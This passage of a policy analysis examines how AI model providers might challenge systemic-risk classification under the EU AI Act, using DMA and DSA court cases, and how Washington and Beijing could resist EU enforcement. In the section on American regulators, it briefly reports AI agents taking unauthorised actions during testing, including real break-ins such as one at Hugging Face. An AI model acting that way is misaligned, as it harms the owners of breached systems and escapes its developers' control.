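The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) reported that the Grand Chamber, which sits for especially important cases, heard the appeal on 12 May 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, ByteDance argued that the DMA contains two tests and that the General Court had merged them. In the General Court, it had similarly distinguished arguments strong enough to justify an investigation from those strong enough to defeat the presumption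 outright. Courthouse News reported that the Commission responded to the wider complaint that the law was catching growing challengers by arguing that TikTok's explosive growth was the reason to act early.

On 15 October Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reported that the judges follow such opinions in about four in five cases and that a ruling was due in the coming months. There was no sign of one by early December.

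Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, noted that the court had asked Biondi to address only two parts of ByteDance's first ground and a request from the Commission, so the opinion does not cover three parts of the company's case. He described the "high degree of plausibility" standard as stricter than ByteDance wanted but less strict than the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" seemed to imply.

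The Commission doesn't always win these cases. In June 2026, an EU court partially sided with Meta in a dispute under the DMA (Euronews, *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*, 2026).

### What a model provider would have to show

The ByteDance judgment does not interpret the AI Act, so its application to AI models has to be inferred. It would probably carry weight, because the Commission's guidelines on the Act use the DMA's word "manifestly". But the Act's own rule on exceptions does not use that word, and guidelines don't bind the courts, so a provider could argue that the Act sets a lower standard.

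The Commission could argue, with good reason, that the AI Act requires more than plausibility. Under the DMA, a company that meets the plausibility standard usually gets an investigation, not an exemption. The AI Act has no such intermediate stage, so if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the model leaves the class. The provider must also "demonstrate" that its model does not present systemic risks, which a court could interpret as a stricter standard. The ruling on ByteDance's appeal may help settle the question, particularly if the judges say whether the DMA contains one test or two.

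Some of ByteDance's arguments would be stronger under the AI Act. TikTok could be a gatekeeper at half the size of Facebook because the DMA's test is whether a platform is important, not whether it is the largest. Under the AI Act, high-impact capabilities have to match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a developer that shows its model is well behind has a real defence. Microsoft's success suggests that the developer should submit scores for its own model and the leading ones on the same benchmarks, covering many tasks, and explain why the gap is large.

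General arguments against a designation would probably fail. A developer's claims that it is a small company competing with giants, or that the extra duties are expensive, resemble the complaints that the Commission could ignore in ByteDance's case. Pointing out that its customers also use other models would not help, because this is true of most models. Nor would arguing that the training took place in China or was paid for there, because the threshold counts operations wherever they happen.

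The ByteDance judgment would help the Commission much less with a model below the compute threshold, because the provider would have no presumption to rebut. DeepSeek V4 may be such a model.

### A home institute's report as evidence

A CAISI report would help if it addressed the point in dispute and arrived in time. For example, a finding that a model trails the frontier by many months relates directly to the compute presumption. Safeguards play no part in classification, so a finding that the model refuses dangerous requests would not help.

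Timing may be the greater difficulty. If the courts apply the ByteDance rule, a provider could not rely on a CAISI report obtained after the Commission's decision, however favourable. A provider hoping to contest its classification should therefore ask for the tests before it notifies the Commission, or at least submit the results before the decision. It could still use a later report to request a reassessment.

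The General Court accepted that a company rebutting a presumption cannot be required to take "excessive or unrealistic steps", which gives some protection to a provider that lacks data. ByteDance could not benefit from this because it was best placed to describe its own services. By the same reasoning, the Commission could expect a developer to supply full test results for its own model, but could hardly expect them for a competitor's unreleased model.

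### How closely judges examine technical findings

EU judges usually leave the Commission some discretion in complex technical and economic matters, but they still check its work. In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a merger case decided in 2005, the Court of Justice held that judges must establish whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the Commission's conclusions.

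A court would therefore be unlikely to choose between benchmarks itself. If the Commission gave more weight to coding than to mathematics and explained why, the judges would probably accept that choice. They would be stricter if the Commission had compared scores from tests with different settings, or had relied on an evaluation that the provider never had a chance to comment on. Even then, the ByteDance judgment suggests that the error would have to affect the outcome. If the Commission misread one of eight benchmarks but the other seven clearly supported its decision, the designation would probably survive.

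Winning in court may also bring only temporary relief. A court that annuls a classification cannot decide for the Commission which models belong in the class, so the Commission could re-examine the model and classify it again in a better-reasoned decision.

### How long a case takes

ByteDance's first ruling came quickly because the General Court expedited the case. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the court did so because the case was urgent and raised novel legal issues of general interest. ByteDance had to shorten its application and drop some of its arguments in exchange. An early case on a model's classification could plausibly be expedited too, since it would also raise new legal issues.

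| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | 5 September 2023 | |
| Action in the General Court | 16 November 2023 | 10 weeks |
| Judgment | 17 July 2024 | 8 months |
| Appeal | 26 September 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Hearing in the Court of Justice | 12 May 2026 | 19½ months |
| Advocate General's opinion | 15 October 2026 | 5 months |

If the Commission designated a model on 1 February 2027 and the case moved at the pace of ByteDance v Commission, the provider would sue in April and have a first ruling in December. An appeal would last into 2030. The provider could ask the Commission for a reassessment before the first ruling. If the provider will replace the model within a year, a lawsuit is therefore mainly useful for settling how the rules apply to later models or for contesting a fine.

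### Duties continue during the case

To have a Commission decision suspended during a lawsuit, a company has to show that its case has some merit and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The court also weighs the company's interests against the public's.

ByteDance feared that it would have to reveal how TikTok profiles its users. On 9 February 2024 the president of the General Court rejected its request, finding that it had not shown the necessary urgency. After ByteDance lost the main case, a TikTok spokesperson said the company had already taken measures to comply before the DMA's duties took effect in March 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act*).

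Amazon got further in a case about the Digital Services Act (DSA). In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without years of delay.

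AI developers would probably face the same obstacle. A general complaint about the cost of testing and reporting would almost certainly fail, because a company can recover financial losses. A developer would have a stronger case against a demand for its model's weights, since a leak could not be reversed. But the Commission could offer to test the model on the developer's own machines, which would make the harm harder to prove.

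### Fines

Judges have more power over a fine than over a classification. Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines on model providers, so it can replace the Commission's assessment of the amount with its own and cancel the fine, lower it, or raise it up to the legal maximum. Companies that appeal therefore risk a higher fine, although increases are rare in practice.

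In competition cases, judges who use this power can consider information that is not in the Commission's decision. If they did the same under the AI Act, a CAISI report that came too late to undo a model's classification might still lead them to reduce a fine, for example by showing that the risk had been smaller than the Commission thought. A provider that had never received a classification decision could probably also argue, when challenging the fine, that its model did not belong in the class.

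### The Digital Services Act

The DSA imposes extra duties on "very large" platforms and search engines. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) puts the threshold at monthly use by 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. A company above that threshold can dispute the count or the law itself, but it cannot avoid the duties by showing that its service is harmless or trails its competitors.

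Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed the Commission's count of more than 83 million users. It sells its own stock alongside other sellers' goods and argued that only the roughly 30 million people who used the part with other sellers' goods should count. In September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission, because Zalando could not show which of its visitors had seen other sellers' offers.

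The operator of Stripchat, an adult video site, made a more technical objection. It reported about 31 million users after subtracting 49% of its visitors because they had viewed only one page. The Commission refused the subtraction because the company's figure for unique visitors already left out most such visits, and it arrived at about 62 million. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the General Court held in October 2026 that the Commission may reject a company's figures if it gives sufficient reasons, and that it did not have to do the analysis the company had left out. A model provider with poor records of its training compute might be in a similar position.

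Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that treating large marketplaces as a systemic risk violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court rejected this in November 2025, finding that lawmakers had made no manifest error in considering that marketplaces of that size could pose such risks. An AI developer could similarly argue that the threshold of 10^25 operations is arbitrary. Amazon's defeat suggests that judges would give lawmakers considerable discretion, although the developer could point out that the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy.

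On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, also on the basis of user numbers. The DSA regulates services that pass on or find other people's information, so the designation covers ChatGPT as a search service but not the GPT models that write its answers. ChatGPT would remain designated if OpenAI replaced the model, and the designation would not cover a bank's software that used the same model.

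The Commission must end a DSA designation if a service stays below the user threshold for a full year, but a fall in ChatGPT's popularity would not take any OpenAI model out of the AI Act's systemic-risk class. OpenAI would also need different arguments under each law. It could contest ChatGPT's DSA status by showing that the Commission had counted people who never used the search function, but that would not help in a dispute over a model's capabilities.

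The two laws overlap when a model is part of a designated service. Under a recital of the AI Act, a provider that manages the risks under the DSA is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. For ChatGPT, this could spare OpenAI from assessing the spread of illegal content twice. It would be unlikely to excuse OpenAI from testing whether the underlying model can break into computer networks, because that danger exists whether or not anyone uses the model to search the web.

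## How Washington and Beijing can resist an EU decision

A company that loses its case in Luxembourg has to comply with the Commission's decision or leave the EU market, but its government may still be able to help. Washington can pressure the EU, mainly through tariffs, while Chinese law can forbid a company from handing over what the Commission requests. The Commission has not publicly designated a model or ordered changes to one, so the best evidence of how the two governments would react comes from disputes over other technology rules.

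### Washington's objections

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that target American technology companies. That July the EU and the United States concluded the Turnberry agreement, which capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. According to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025), Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the agreement also promised American digital companies fair treatment. He spoke days after the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the DSA.

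Greer's complaints grew sharper in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he calculated that the EU's fines on Google came to more than 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute. He also argued that two other DMA decisions forced Google to give away its technology. Some European politicians have added to the suspicion that the EU is motivated by money. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a column campaigning for trade action, quoted the French Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, describing a Google fine as "a new revenue stream".

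In September 2026 the US Department of Justice asked the General Court for permission to support X's challenge to its fine. The Commission had based the fine on the turnover of all the companies that Musk ultimately controls. The department objected in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) that this reached American companies with no connection to the service at issue.

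This argument matters for AI because Musk also controls xAI. Suppose a model provider has a turnover of €1 billion and its owner's other companies have €100 billion. If the Commission counted only the provider's turnover, the highest fine under the AI Act would be €30 million. If it counted the whole group's, it would be about €3 billion.

Washington has also objected to the AI Act's rules on models. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice, and the administration later accused Brussels of forcing companies to sign the final version. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that the costs fall mostly on American companies because they are the leading suppliers of AI to Europe, and that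 this could help China catch up. Nagrath is right about who pays most, but a Chinese or French developer of an equally large model would have the same duties.

### Tariffs, sanctions and export controls

Washington's main trade weapon is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It covers foreign government conduct that is "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, according to JD Supra's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations Of 16 US Trade Partners* (2026). An EU rule could therefore qualify without breaking any trade agreement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the administration came to rely on Section 301 after the Supreme Court ruled in early 2026 against the tariffs it had imposed under an emergency-powers law.

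On 24 July 2026, the day after the Google fine, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation into the EU's treatment of American technology companies. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* reported that he said that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that he expected a substantial tariff. But on 28 November Townhall was still urging him to open the investigation formally, so he had apparently not done so by then.

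A formal investigation would take months. USTR, Greer's office, opened investigations into manufacturing overcapacity on 11 March 2026. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) reported on 1 December that USTR was proposing a 15% tariff on EU goods, with public hearings to start in late January. At that pace, an investigation of EU technology rules opened on 1 February 2027 would lead to a proposal in late October. Trump could save time by reviving his first-term investigation of European digital taxes, but a tax investigation would be an awkward basis for retaliating against a decision on an AI model.

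Tariffs could cost Europe far more than the Commission could collect in fines from an AI developer. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so a one-point tariff increase on all of them would come to about €5 billion a year. American importers would pay part of this, and European exporters would bear the rest through lower prices or lost sales. The largest possible AI Act fine on a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The 27 commissioners take major decisions together, and those responsible for trade or industry would have good reason to question a fine that risked new tariffs.

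USTR has also threatened individual European companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reported that USTR named several that sell freely in America, including Mistral and Capgemini, and noted that US law permits fees or restrictions on foreign services. USTR did not connect its threat to the AI Act, but restrictions on Mistral or Capgemini would hurt the EU's AI plans. Capgemini is helping to build the AI Office's cyber tests.

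A few weeks after the X fine, the State Department also announced sanctions on five people, including former commissioner Thierry Breton, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*. An outside expert invited to evaluate an American model for the AI Office might consider these sanctions before accepting.

Export controls would be the most direct way to obstruct an evaluation. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. If Washington brought back such a rule, an American developer might need a licence to send weights to the AI Office. The Office could test the model on the developer's machines in the United States instead, unless the rule also covered remote access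 by foreigners.

The EU could retaliate using its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which lets it restrict trade, services and access to public contracts if another country uses trade measures to force a change in EU policy. The member states would first have to agree, by a qualified majority, that coercion was taking place, and those that export a lot to America might be reluctant to do so.

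### American authorities are asking similar questions

While Washington objects to European regulation, its own agencies are investigating the same developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has issued civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is more than 50 pages long and demands records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, citing Axios. The FTC wants to know whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unauthorised actions by their models during testing, and plans to question senior executives under oath.

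These demands largely overlap with the questions the European Commission sent the two companies in November about the summer's break-ins. The Commission has to show that the AI Act covers a model still in testing. The FTC does not, but it would have to prove that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when cybersecurity tests in which they instruct agents lead to real hacks.

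The White House has moved towards some supervision of its own. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* reported that the administration had proposed a vetting system for AI models, surprising companies that had expected a hands-off policy. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Meta had earlier refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

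The accord is voluntary, and no regulator can fine a company for breaking it. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's approach. Even so, the accord and the subpoenas make it harder for Washington to claim that the European Commission's safety questions are a pretext for attacking American companies. Washington can still object to a foreign regulator asking those questions, to the size of the fines, or to companies having to answer similar questions twice.

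### What Chinese law stops a company from handing over

A Chinese provider may face a legal conflict as soon as the Commission asks it for documents. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar rule for personal data. The Data Security Law does not define a law-enforcement body, but the Commission would probably count as one when it demands information under threat of a fine.

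Some of what the AI Office might want from DeepSeek lies outside these rules:

| What the Office might ask for | Where it is | Probable effect of Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Available to anyone | None |
| Answers through the API | DeepSeek's servers, but already sold to customers abroad | Little or none |
| Technical documentation | China, unless an EU representative holds a copy | Depends on where the copy is and how it got there |
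| Records of training compute | China | Approval needed |
| Employee-level access to unreleased models | China | Approval needed |

An authorised representative could be a partial solution, because it would hold a copy of the technical documentation. DeepSeek could argue that a copy in Dublin is not data stored in China. Beijing might reply that sending it there for a foreign regulator's use evaded the rule, so a cautious company would ask for approval first. The rules would most obstruct a check on training compute, which depends on the company's own records.

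If Beijing refused permission, DeepSeek would have to break either Chinese law or the AI Act. A serious violation of the Chinese law carries a fine of up to 5 million yuan, or roughly €600,000, while the AI Act's maximum fine is at least €15 million. But the Chinese authorities can also suspend the company's business and fine the responsible employees, and DeepSeek's staff and offices are in China. The Commission would struggle to collect a large fine from a company with few assets in Europe. DeepSeek would therefore probably obey Beijing, and the Commission's more realistic sanction would be to restrict DeepSeek's sales in the EU.

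EU courts have already dealt with a similar conflict. In April 2024, while investigating foreign subsidies, the Commission searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded access to employees' mailboxes on servers in China. Nuctech asked the General Court to suspend the demand, arguing among other things that Chinese law prevented it from complying. The court's president refused in August 2024, and the Court of Justice rejected an appeal in March 2025. These were interim rulings, but they suggest that a Chinese prohibition would not excuse a provider in an EU court.

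China has other rules against foreign jurisdiction, though they fit an AI Act case less well. Under 2021 rules, its Commerce Ministry can forbid companies to comply with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict their trade with third countries, but an EU decision about sales in the EU would not restrict that kind of trade. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, to which the Chinese government added detailed regulations in 2025, allows visa bans and asset freezes against people involved in discriminatory measures. Beijing could try to apply this law to a ban on a Chinese model, but using it against a designation that left the model on sale would be extreme.

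China controls disclosure on the grounds that a foreign investigator should go through the government of the country where the data is, which is how states normally exchange evidence. The EU takes a similar position on its own data. Under Article 48 of its data-protection regulation, a foreign authority's order to transfer personal data generally counts only if it rests on an international agreement. One difference is that the Chinese rule covers every kind of data.

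### Beijing's response to the American ban on DeepSeek

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with other companies' tools built with DeepSeek. The ban does not bind the military or the intelligence services. The Standard reported that the department feared the tools could pass sensitive data to China, where DeepSeek has its servers and where the law gives the government "extensive authority" over private companies' infrastructure. That concern is reasonable when staff use DeepSeek's own service. The ban also covers tools that run the open weights on American servers, where the concern is weaker because the tools need not send anything to China.

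Beijing replied the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, according to Daily Sabah, and the ministry promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. Neither outlet reported any countermeasure. The two governments had agreed a month earlier to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, and their leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen in November. These plans may have encouraged restraint.

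Designating DeepSeek V4 would be milder than this ban because Europeans could still use the model, so Beijing would probably respond with a similar statement. An order to withdraw V4 from the EU would be more serious and could lead China to retaliate. After the EU shut Chinese companies out of large public contracts for medical devices in June 2025, China imposed a similar restriction on European companies within weeks. European AI developers sell very little in China, so Beijing would find it harder to retaliate in kind and might target other goods instead.

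DeepSeek might also deny that EU law applies to it, as the companies behind its chatbot did when Italy's data-protection authority questioned them in January 2025. They also said they did not operate in Italy. The authority then ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek has since become more open about safety, as its December 2026 risk policy shows, so it might give the AI Office a fuller answer.

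### Has the pressure worked?

American pressure has had some effect on the enforcement of other EU laws, but there is no documented case in which it stopped or changed a step under the AI Act. The dates of the main events show how often the Commission has gone ahead:

| Date | Pressure | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Tariff talks with Washington | Fined Google $3.5 billion, a few days later than planned |
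| December 2025 | American demands for fair treatment after the trade deal | Fined X €120 million |
| July 2026 | Members of Congress called for a Section 301 investigation | Fined Google €890 million two days after the press reported the call |
| 24 July 2026 | Trump announced the investigation and threatened tariffs | Sent its first AI Act requests for information a month later |
| 24 September 2026 | The US government backed X in court | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November |

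The clearest effect of American pressure was the delay of Google's fine in September 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Commission had meant to fine Google on a Monday, but Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, objected because he was worried about American tariffs on European cars. The Commission announced the fine that Friday, and Trump responded by threatening new tariffs, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026).

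White House restrictions have also slowed European access to Claude Mythos by complicating ENISA's talks about the model. Similar restrictions could delay the AI Office.

Other possible effects are speculation. The Commission has not publicly designated or evaluated a model, and fear of tariffs could be one reason. But its enforcement powers were only four months old and its safety unit was small, which would also explain this. The Google fine of July 2026 was well under 1% of the company's annual revenue, although the DMA allows up to 10%. That might reflect political caution or the Commission's view of the offence. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, as American companies had wanted, but many European companies had lobbied for a delay too. It did not change the articles on the systemic-risk class, which is hard to explain if Washington was dictating the changes.

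Companies do not always follow their government's lead either. X is fighting its fine with American support, but it also changed its service to comply. It relabelled its paid blue checkmarks, one of the practices it was fined for, before the Commission accepted its compliance plan in July. AI developers with large European revenues would have the same incentive to comply while their cases continue.

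The Commission denies that political pressure affects its work. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports that after the Justice Department backed X, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that nothing would change in relations with Washington because of one case. The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, three days after the American midterm elections, are consistent with this denial. Political pressure for enforcement also comes from within Europe, including from members of the European Parliament who think the AI Office is too cautious.

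### The push for a global agreement

The Commission is also seeking an agreement that would make such confrontations less likely. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the EU hoped a weaker Trump would be easier to persuade, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and were likely to happen again.

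The midterms may change less than the EU hopes. *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) points out that Democrats lack the 60 votes they would normally need to pass AI legislation in the Senate, and that Trump has threatened a veto. A treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of senators. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Friendlier Congress, restless president* notes that Trump keeps extensive powers over tariffs and might look for victories abroad after losing at home. An agreement that needs the president's signature would still depend on Trump, who signed an accord with companies in September but has rejected binding limits on them.

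In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, lawmakers broadly supported cooperation with Washington and Beijing but disagreed over how strictly to regulate AI in Europe (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Commissioner Jozef Síkela told them that the EU wanted to work with other countries on model evaluation, verification and peer review. An agreement in these areas could give the AI Office and foreign institutes the common testing standard they now lack.

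The EU's digital ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just published another essay calling for slower AI development, and the company had reported that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reported that Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to take a common position and start work on an international agreement. Anne Le Hénanff of France said that Europe should help to shape the rules, and rejected the view that AI safety was a matter for other parts of the world.

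Other ministers were more reserved, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Poland's Dariusz Standerski said legislation was not the solution and called for more investment in cybersecurity and for automatic defences. Germany's Karsten Wildberger thought that the developers' calls for a slowdown deserved serious attention, but that the decision was not Europe's to make while it was still trying to catch up.

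Some proposals go further than an agreement on principles. Finland and Norway have led an initiative for an international monitoring body, and the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to support Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI. Such a body could report on American and Chinese models, so that the Commission would not be both accuser and regulator. But it would need access to developers' records, and Beijing would have to approve that access for Chinese companies under the same law that restricts what they can give the AI Office.
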